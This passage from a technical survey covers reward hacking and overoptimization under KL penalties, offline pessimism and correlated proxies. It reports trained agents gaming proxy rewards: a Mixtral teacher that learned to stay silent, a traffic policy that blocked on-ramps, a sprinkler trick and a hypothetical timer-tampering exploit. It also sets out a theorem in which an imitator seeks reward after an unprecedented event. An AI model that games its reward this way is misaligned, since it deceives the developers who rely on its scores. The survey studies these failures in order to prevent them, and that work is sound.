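Other work has found further gaps between the ideal penalty and what training produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests very simple models that predict each symbol from the one before it and can't represent the filtered distribution exactly. For all eight starting models, training with a weak KL penalty made nearly all outputs valid but destroyed their variety. *ARMOR* (2026) explains how a model can narrow its behavior while incurring little penalty. The KL term penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy, but hardly penalizes dropping outputs that are common there. Dropping a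 behavior with a reference probability of 1% adds only about 0.01 nats to the penalty, so a policy can abandon many sound approaches and settle on shortcuts that the reference already contains.

An implementation can also differ from the stated objective. GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others for the same prompt, often learns from samples drawn from a slightly older version of the policy. Zhang and colleagues show that its KL term lacks the weight that would correct for this, so GRPO does not in general follow the gradient of the objective it is meant to maximize. They add the weight and also periodically update the reference policy, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

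### When the reference policy is an imitation

The guarantees so far compare the new policy with the reference policy. Designers usually want a guarantee relative to a policy they trust, such as careful human behavior, but the reference is an imitator trained to predict that behavior. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the imitator does not ensure staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it one time in a thousand, and the new policy matches the imitator exactly. The KL divergence from the new policy to the imitator is then zero, but the divergence from the new policy to the person is infinite. Training makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but this doesn't prevent the imitator from sometimes taking actions the person never takes.

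Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable rule that could have produced the person's past actions. Each rule starts with a weight of 2 to the power −*L*, where *L* is the length in bits of the program that computes it. The imitator then updates the weights based on how well each rule predicts the data.

The proof constructs rules that the imitator cannot exclude. For any rule A that fits the data, there is a rule B that copies A until some event *E* happens, then takes whatever actions earn near-maximal reward. If *E* has never happened, A and B have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favor either one. B needs a slightly longer program than A, but if it is at most Δ bits longer, B keeps at least 2^−Δ times A's weight. Every rule has such a partner, so together the partners hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight.

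When *E* happens, the imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking program gives it. A policy that follows this program has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues. The number Δ is a constant plus the lengths of the descriptions of the event, the reward function, and a number that sets the target reward. None of these depends on how safely the person behaved. The agent can therefore imitate the person until something simple and unprecedented happens, then use its KL budget to seek reward.

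More training data helps very little, because the amount of data does not appear in the bound. As simple events occur, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

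For practical systems, the size of Δ matters. A program that plans ahead and maximizes reward could take hundreds of bits or more, and then the theorem gives no reason to worry about a lifetime limit of 10 nats. But developers often set a penalty per token (a word or part of a word), and an agent that writes a million tokens and diverges by an average of 0.001 nats on each accumulates 1,000 nats. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. For real models, it suggests only the weaker claim that a good imitator should keep some probability on simple behavior in new situations, even behavior the person would never choose, and that reinforcement learning can amplify that behavior.

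Switching to another measure of distance could make things worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy moves from some outcomes to others, regardless of how rare those outcomes were. In the example, moving 10 percentage points from the routine answer to the two novel ones gives a distance of 0.1, and the distance would be the same if the reference policy never gave the novel answers. Under a KL limit, actions that the reference policy never takes remain impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes reward under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. If near-maximal proxy reward requires an exploit, all of the allowed change goes toward the exploit.

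### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for this kind of amplification in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. The agent started from the same model, which was also the reference policy. After each student reply, a separate program rated from 0 to 1 how positive the reply sounded, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

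A constant penalty per token worked badly because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or, when the penalty was too strong, learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total KL divergence per conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

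The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for many replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it on the first few silences. After that, the reference model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added very little to the KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used most of the budget on silence, with moderate success.

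In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo usually rated the less optimized teacher higher. It chose the original model over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations on the same total KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. They conclude that developers should monitor the total KL divergence of an episode rather than the average per token.

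A policy that always gives the same response can stay within 10 nats of the reference policy only if the reference policy gives that response with a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. The agent was therefore probably much further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behavior the imitator has not excluded. It doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

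Always playing a Go move as rare as move 37 gives a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, the same as always giving one of the novel answers in the example. This is just under the smaller budget of 10 nats, which was enough to make the teacher worse. Three such moves in a game would add up to about 28 nats, more than the larger budget. The comparison shows only that the sizes are similar. The reference policies and tasks are very different, and the experiment did not test budgets below 10 nats to see where the harm begins.

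A reference policy can also exclude too much. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn with a penalty for departing from a network trained on expert examples. In situations far from the examples, the network's predictions are often poor, yet its estimated uncertainty falls. The KL penalty then becomes enormous and pulls the robot toward bad actions where it needs to find good ones itself.

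They demonstrated this by training a simulated hand to open a door. The reference policies all predicted the same average actions and differed only in how uncertain they were. With the usual neural network methods for estimating uncertainty, the trained hand succeeded at most 20% of the time. With a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its examples, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Greater uncertainty lowered the penalty for useful new behavior here, but in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues it does the same for harmful new behavior. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that asks a person for help when its hypotheses disagree.

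### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even with a fully trustworthy reference policy if the proxy reward sometimes contains enormous errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as desired.

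A policy can greatly raise its average proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy by making huge errors slightly more common. Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² for *t* above 1, so errors above a million have a total probability of one in a trillion. If a new policy raises this to one in 10,000 and keeps the proportions among all other outcomes the same, the average proxy reward rises by about 100 or more, because one time in 10,000 it includes an error of at least a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.0017 nats. Producing errors above a billion one time in ten million gives at least the same gain with a divergence of about 0.000002 nats. If the error instead had a lighter tail, exceeding *t* with probability e^−*t*, getting a gain of 100 from the same kind of shift would require a divergence of about 100 nats.

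With heavy-tailed rewards, the sum *Z* in the formula for the optimum is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy. If the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, its average returns to its level under the reference policy as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that the optimization has not improved the true reward. The theorem shows that such policies exist and score extremely well. Which policy training finds depends on the details, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence will both grow, possibly along with the true reward.

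Such a policy would be hard to recognize because it acts like the reference policy almost all the time. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, objected that training would have to encounter the extreme rewards, and that developers could easily spot them as outliers. The author conceded that detection was "difficult" and not "impossible", but worried that future systems might work out such strategies internally without first trying them in training.

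Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add about 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two reward models, although a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

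Light tails are not enough to make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. But they think independence fails in practice. In the three-answer example it fails completely, because the entire error belongs to the one answer with a bad true reward. A weaker condition, that the errors average zero at every level of quality, isn't enough either. A proxy can meet it while being exact for unusually good and bad answers and having large random errors for ordinary ones, and the highest scores will then go mostly to ordinary answers with large positive errors. Earlier experiments found overoptimization even though the reward models they tested appear light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence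 is the cause.

Heavy tails themselves have simpler remedies. A limit on how much more likely any action can become, as in a quantilizer, still works. A chi-squared penalty, which penalizes large increases in probability much more than a KL penalty does, works if the error has finite variance. Designers can also cap the reward, which prevents infinite scores but can hide real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true gains and losses are heavy-tailed. A capped reward would give it no incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. A reward capped at 1 would also give a new algorithm worth 100 the same score as one worth 1.

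## Offline reinforcement learning: assuming the worst where data are thin

A KL penalty stays the same however much designers learn about the new behavior. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, such as health records or recordings of human driving, and cannot try anything new. It offers a penalty that shrinks as data about an action accumulate.

### Lucky errors

A learner with a fixed dataset tends to overvalue actions that the dataset rarely contains. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.5 and appears 10,000 times, while 100 other actions have a true reward of 0 and appear once each. If each recorded reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average for the first action is very close to 0.5, but the highest of the 100 single observations is typically about 2.5. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore typically choose one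 with a true reward of 0 and estimate its reward at about 2.5.

Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favors actions whose value has been overestimated. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the learner's errors and its choices. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a society where good deeds usually, but not always, lead to a good end. A robot that observes only a few lives, including some wicked people who fared well, can easily learn that wicked deeds lead to a good end.

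Long tasks make the problem worse because the dataset has to cover many more situations, and an error in the estimated value of a late step distorts the estimates for every earlier step that leads to it.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves that overestimates do more damage than underestimates. It bounds the loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate by the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated, even if all the others are. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. Buckman and colleagues expect large overestimates to be common in practice, because there are far more possible policies than data and most policies are bad.

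More observations correct a lucky error, but not an exploit, whose overestimate comes from the reward itself.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The remedy is to subtract an uncertainty term from each estimate. If an action appears *n* times, the typical random error in its average reward is proportional to 1/√*n*, so the learner ranks actions by

average recorded reward − *b*/√*n*,

where *b* is a positive number. The penalty has to cover the luckiest error among all the actions, which is much larger than a typical one. In the example with 101 actions, *b* = 1 would leave the luckiest action at about 1.5, still far above the well-known action. A standard formula for *k* actions, *b* = √(2 ln(*k*/δ)), ensures that with probability at least 1 − δ no lower estimate exceeds the true reward. For 101 actions and 95% confidence, *b* is about 3.9. The luckiest action then falls to about −1.4, and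 the learner picks the well-known one at 0.46.

Jin and colleagues extend this idea to tasks with many steps with pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that works backward from the last step. For each situation and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, then subtracts an uncertainty term. It keeps the result between zero and the maximum possible reward from the remaining steps. The algorithm chooses the action with the highest result and uses that result as the situation's value when it evaluates the step before. Uncertainty about a later step therefore lowers the value of the steps that lead to it. Algorithms that can explore often add the same term as a bonus instead of subtracting it, to encourage actions with little data.

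If the uncertainty terms are large enough to cover the errors, the loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the sum of these terms along the best policy's own path. The proof is short for a single decision:

- The chosen action's true reward is at least its lower estimate.
- That lower estimate is at least as high as the best action's, because the learner chose the highest.
- The best action's lower estimate is at most two penalties below its true reward, one for a possible unlucky error and one for the subtraction.

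Only the best action's penalty appears in the result, so scarce data about the other actions doesn't matter. In a simple task without randomness, each term is proportional to 1/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times that step of the best policy appears in the dataset. Four times as much data about those steps roughly halves the possible loss. The learner can do much better than the people it learns from, even if no single recorded attempt contains all the good steps.

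The guarantee is of little use for a new good behavior that is missing from the dataset. The penalty on that behavior would be as large as the possible reward, and Jin and colleagues prove that in general no other method can avoid this dependence on coverage. They also assume that the recorded rewards come from the real task, so their theorem accounts for chance errors in the data but not for a reward that is systematically wrong.

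### Ten thousand logged answers

Suppose the designers of the program-speeding system have logged 10,000 answers from the reference policy, and each novel answer appears once. With a penalty of 1/√*n*, the lower estimates are as follows.

| Answer | Times logged | Average proxy reward | Penalty | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answer | 9,998 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Novel good answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
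| Novel exploit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner gives the routine answer instead of either novel one. Only three more honest observations of the good answer would change this. The good answer's average would stay at 1, its penalty would fall to 1/√4 = 0.5, and its lower estimate would rise to 0.5, just above the routine answer's. A KL penalty on the good answer would not change.

An honest observation measures the true reward, for example by timing the program on a separate machine and checking its output. Three such observations of the exploit would each record −1, lowering its average to −0.5 and its lower estimate to −1. If the three observations came instead from the timer that the exploit tampers with, each would record 1, and the exploit's lower estimate would be 0.5, the same as the good answer's.

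Collecting a longer log has the same defect. In this example, pessimism excludes the exploit only while the log is short. Among 40,000 answers from the reference policy, each of the two novel answers would appear about four times. Both would have a lower estimate of 0.5, compared with 0.495 for the routine answer, so the learner would choose arbitrarily between the new algorithm and the broken program.

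The penalty of 1/√*n* is also fairly mild. If the noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the usual formula for three options at 95% confidence would give a penalty of about 2.9/√*n*, and the good answer would need about 30 honest observations to overtake the routine one.

### Penalizing distance or uncertainty

Buckman and colleagues compare uncertainty penalties with penalties on a policy's distance from the behavior in the dataset, which work much like a KL penalty. They show that a distance penalty is an uncertainty penalty that assumes maximum uncertainty about anything that departs from that behavior. Estimating the uncertainty from the data can only improve on that assumption. With unlimited data, a learner with an uncertainty penalty finds the best policy, but one with a fixed distance penalty may not.

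Their experiments in a small grid world agreed with these predictions. They varied the data-collecting policy from random to optimal and the dataset size from 1 to 200,000 moves. They also used four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded moves each. A learner without pessimism did well on varied data but poorly on data from a near-optimal player. The pessimistic learner imitated the near-optimal player and improved somewhat on more varied play. In the game Freeway, however, it barely outperformed imitation, while the learner without pessimism played nearly perfectly on moderately varied data.

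Uncertainty is hard to estimate with neural networks because situations in a large task rarely repeat exactly, so we can't rely on counting how often each one appears in the data. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues thought that only distance penalties were feasible for these networks. Deng and colleagues instead train several networks on different resamples of the data and use their disagreement as the penalty. They attribute earlier failures of this approach to poor uncertainty estimates, especially at the start of training. Their method therefore starts with an extra penalty for departing from the recorded actions and gradually removes it as the estimates improve. It matched or beat the best methods of the time on a standard benchmark, so a distance penalty may be most useful as a temporary measure.

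### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Pessimism sometimes protects against a wrong reward, although the theory does not guarantee this. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, mostly on simulated robots. They replaced the true rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of the agents still behaved well, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

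One task is to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. In one dataset of mediocre attempts, the robot stayed up for 457 steps on average. Agents trained on the true reward with ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, stayed up for 808 steps out of a possible 1,000. Agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards stayed up for at least 997 steps, including those trained on the reversed reward, which penalized the robot for every step it remained upright.

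Li, Misra and colleagues explain this by two biases acting together. Pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay in situations that the dataset covers, which they call a survival instinct. The dataset covers mostly good situations, because a recording stops when the robot falls. They also deleted the falls before training on wrong rewards, so an agent could not fall without leaving the data. They show the same effect in a grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, and counted as lasting forever if it reached the key. Pessimistic value iteration found the key with every wrong reward, while plain imitation failed.

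The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. In a task where a running robot can't fall and every recording lasts 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The effect also depends on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, did badly with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking robot. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, it scored 81 on one dataset with the true reward, but 2 with all-zero rewards, 1 with random rewards and 14.5 with reversed rewards.

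The researchers also used the true reward to choose the degree of pessimism for most algorithms. For each combination of dataset and wrong reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one that performed best in the real task. A developer with only a wrong reward could not do this.

These agents resist a wrong reward because the reward has less influence on what they do. The same mechanism can also weaken the influence of a correct reward for a rare improvement. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that an agent may inherit social biases from its data, and that correcting the rewards would not easily remove them. They also find that a more varied dataset can improve how well an agent performs when trained with the true reward, but makes it more sensitive to errors in the reward.

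### Is pessimism the best rule?

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that mathematics alone does not favor pessimism. They study single decisions among several options and rank each option by its average recorded reward plus α/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the option appears in the data. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, neutral when it is zero and optimistic when it is positive.

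Xiao and colleagues compare the rules by regret, the expected difference in reward between the best option and the chosen one. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret. They prove that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too large in either direction. The worst case depends on the option with the least data. That option may be much better or much worse than it looks, and no rule can protect against both possibilities.

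Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet the more demanding standard of coming close to the best achievable regret on every individual problem. They construct two mirror-image problems, so a rule biased toward the first option does extremely well on one and badly on the other. An unbiased rule balances its performance across the two, but on each problem its regret is far higher than that of the rule biased in the right direction. The ratio between these regrets grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

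The better rule depends on which options the data cover. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option has plenty of data, while the optimistic rule does well if all the bad options do, because any option that remains uncertain is then good. In simulations with 100 options, the pessimistic rule did better when the data came mostly from the best or tenth-best option. The optimistic rule did better when the data rarely included the best options and covered the others evenly.

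A discovery looks like a rare but excellent option among well-known inferior ones. But the program-speeding example also contains an equally rare exploit. The optimistic rule would score both novel answers at 2 and the routine one at 0.51, so it would choose the exploit as readily as the good answer.

Xiao and colleagues still offer two arguments for pessimism. The first is that the case that favors it is more common. Suppose it is random which options have plenty of data and which have almost none. With ten options, five of them well covered, the pessimistic rule has a better regret bound than the optimistic one with a probability of at least 99.6%. With only two options, this falls to 50%. The argument depends on random coverage, but the options covered by a reference policy that avoids bad behavior are far from random.

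The second argument uses a different standard, which divides the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's reward, even for someone who knows which option that is. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. This agrees with the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, which also measures the loss against the uncertainty about the best policy.

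The division makes a large loss count for less where the best option has little data. Missing a discovery therefore counts for little, because its value would have been very hard to estimate. Whether to divide is a judgment about which losses matter. Dividing is reasonable for a hospital that wants to make the most of its records, but less so for a laboratory that hopes to find something its records barely contain.

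### Doing without the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that explicit pessimism is often unnecessary. Their Bayesian method fits many models of the world to the data and trains an agent to do well on average across them, instead of in the worst one. The agent remembers what has happened so far in its current attempt, so it can adapt as it learns which model is right.

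They illustrate this with a gambling machine with two arms. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. A learner with a large enough uncertainty penalty pulls the first arm forever. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm briefly, then keeps whichever is better. This experiment loses a little if the second arm is worse and gains much more if that arm is a lot better.

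This works only if the agent sees true rewards while in use and can recover from a bad trial. Suppose the program-speeding system had 100 similar tasks and saw the true reward after each. If it tried the exploit once and then gave the new algorithm 99 times, it would earn 98 in total, compared with 50 for giving the routine answer every time. If it saw only the proxy, it would never learn that it should switch from the exploit to the new algorithm. If a single exploit could do irreversible harm, even one trial would be a mistake, which is one reason to build agents that ask a trusted mentor first.

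Ni and colleagues tested the method on 33 datasets, mostly of simulated robots. It had the best average score on seven of them, three by a statistically significant margin, but the best pessimistic methods did better overall. On the main set of 12 walking and running datasets, the method averaged 80.1 and the best pessimistic method 83.6. On a set of mazes, the scores were 28.8 and 64.9.

The Bayesian method was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The low-quality results fit the gambling example, since poor data leave more room for improvement outside what they cover.

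Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty of increasing strength to their own method. The table shows average scores, excluding the mazes where the method scored zero.

| Penalty strength | Main walking and running set | Second walking and running set | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
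| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

A mild penalty made little difference to the average score on the main set, while the strongest lowered it by more than a quarter. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favors the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. Other pessimistic methods did much better on the mazes, so the maze results are not evidence against pessimism in general.

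The method also retains some caution. The agent practices on imagined sequences of events, and each sequence stops when the models disagree more than they ever do on the real data. Ni and colleagues found that these sequences had to be long, often 64 to 512 steps. When a stricter limit on disagreement cut them short, the agent badly overestimated how well it would do, and its performance often collapsed. Removing the penalty brings back the problem of lucky errors, so something else has to control it.

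### When new data arrive

Many developers train a system offline and then let it continue learning from its own experience. New experience can show whether an unfamiliar action is good, but the low estimates from offline training can hinder this learning. *ANCHOR* (2026) finds that keeping CQL's penalty during this second stage can limit the system's final performance. Continuing to train on the old data, by contrast, makes the beginning of the second stage more stable, and performance often drops sharply without that data.

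Removing the penalty when ordinary online learning begins also hurts performance. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the stronger CQL's penalty was during offline training, the more performance dropped at the switch. This is likely because familiar actions start with values that are far too low, so almost any new action looks better. Cal-QL, a variant that keeps the estimates from falling too low, avoided the drop but then improved much more slowly.

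The outcome also depends on how long the second stage lasts. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), further training with IQL, another offline method, lowered performance in almost every test. When the researchers extended one of these tests, on the hopping robot, to a million steps, performance fell sharply, then recovered and finally exceeded its starting level.

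Other methods recover sooner. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long its method took to return to its earlier performance after the initial drop. The median over 24 runs was 12,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000. A simulated robot can fall over for that long without damage, but for real use the paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

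## Lower bounds on the reward: penalizing doubt instead of distance

Counts of past data are of little use for a language model's long answers, which hardly ever repeat, so developers need some other sign that a score is unreliable. The methods in this section aim to replace the proxy reward of an answer with a lower estimate,

proxy reward − λ × doubt about that reward,

where the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer could then be very unusual and still keep a high score, as long as there is good reason to trust the score.

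*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues for this approach by criticizing penalties on a policy's distance from the reference policy. Reward models tend to fail in particular ways, such as overrating long answers. But under a distance penalty, according to the paper, "all possible OOD responses are penalized equally" (OOD means out of distribution, or unlike the training data), whether or not their scores are likely to be wrong. The penalty therefore also rejects answers that are truly better and only slightly unusual.

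In the program-speeding example, a distance penalty can't distinguish the new algorithm from the broken timer. Suppose a penalty based on doubt instead subtracts 0.1 from the new algorithm's estimated reward and 1.2 from the broken timer's. Their lower estimates are then 0.9 and −0.2, and the system chooses the new algorithm over the routine answer, which scores 0.5. The difficulty is finding a measure of doubt that is in fact higher for exploits than for discoveries.

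### Disagreement among reward models

One measure of doubt is disagreement between reward models. Developers train several models to predict the same human judgments, then score each answer by the lowest rating it receives, or by the average rating minus a multiple of the variance. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. studied such ensembles in 2023.

Suppose three reward models give the new algorithm 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and the broken-timer exploit 0, 1 and 2. Both average 1. The minimum is 0.9 for the new algorithm and 0 for the exploit, and subtracting the variance from the average gives about 0.99 and 0.33. Under either rule, the new algorithm scores highest and the exploit scores below the routine answer.

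But the models may also share an error. If all three were trained on examples in which a short measured time always meant a fast program, each may give the broken timer a 1. The exploit's minimum is then 1 and the new algorithm's is 0.9, so the ensemble scores the exploit higher. Adding more models trained on the same examples would not help. Yu and colleagues cite Eisenstein and others' finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and add that training several large reward models is expensive.

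Later comparisons are mixed. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with various reward models, including their own, InfoRM, and had GPT-4 compare the answers on four test sets. InfoRM beat the ensembles almost everywhere, and its margins allow an indirect comparison of the other methods. On all four test sets, using an ensemble's minimum reward did better against InfoRM than using its average reward for both Llama models, but worse for Mistral and Qwen. If pessimism about disagreement were the main benefit of an ensemble, the minimum should have done better more consistently. A newer variant, which merges several reward models into one by averaging their weights, did worse than the minimum in all 16 comparisons.

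The margins also suggest that an ensemble is not always a good substitute for a distance penalty. In helpfulness tests with Llama2-7B, InfoRM beat a single reward model with a KL penalty by 64.4% to 9.9%, with the rest ties, and beat the minimum of an ensemble by a smaller margin, 44.0% to 17.7%. On harmlessness, InfoRM's margin was larger against the ensemble (49.1% to 16.3%) than against the single model with a KL penalty (34.9% to 28.4%).

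### Trusting a proxy as far as it correlates

Another approach starts from how good the proxy is overall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in typical behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, a high average speed usually goes with short commutes. But a policy trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while cars on the ramps stood still.

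They call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, a number above 0, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Measure each gain relative to the reference policy and divide it by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

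Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, under the new policy, of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its reference probability, minus 1. For a policy that always gives one answer with reference probability *p*, the divergence is 1/*p* − 1. If the right side is above zero, the true reward must have improved.

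The original three-answer example does not meet the theorem's condition. The exploit does more harm than the new algorithm does good, so the correlation is about −0.45. Adding the laborious optimization to the reference policy's answers, as before, raises the correlation to about 0.89, and the theorem then applies. The table converts the guarantees back to ordinary units of reward. Its third column uses a sharper bound from a later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026).

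| Policy | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the laborious optimization | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Always the new algorithm | −1.65 | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| Always the exploit | −1.65 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

Both bounds show that the laborious optimization is a real improvement, which designers could not learn from the proxy alone. The two novel answers have the same guarantees, because the guarantees depend only on the proxy reward, the reference probability and one value of *r* for the whole proxy. In this method, doubt applies to the proxy as a whole. It changes the size of the penalty for distance, but is the same for two equally rare answers with the same score.

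The theorem also requires that the new policy never do anything the reference policy never does, so it gives no guarantee for a discovery that has zero probability under the reference policy. And designers need to know *r*, which depends on the true reward.

### Five simulations and a worst case

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty to occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. A KL penalty usually compares only the actions chosen in each situation. The difference matters in a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty increases when glucose levels are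 unusual, so it partly addresses the problem of ordinary steps adding up to an extraordinary plan.

The other tests were the traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation whose proxy omits the political downside of lockdowns, a small tomato-watering world where standing in a sprinkler makes all the plants look watered, and RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows median true rewards (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

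| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

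Without a penalty, training made the true reward much worse in every setting. The chi-squared penalty prevented this and beat the KL penalty each time, though only slightly in RLHF, where the answer is a single step and occupancy is the same as the distribution of answers. It achieved about 86% of the gain from training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic one. These figures are favorable because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers who see only the proxy could not identify.

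Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst case for a policy with an average proxy reward of *P* is

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²).

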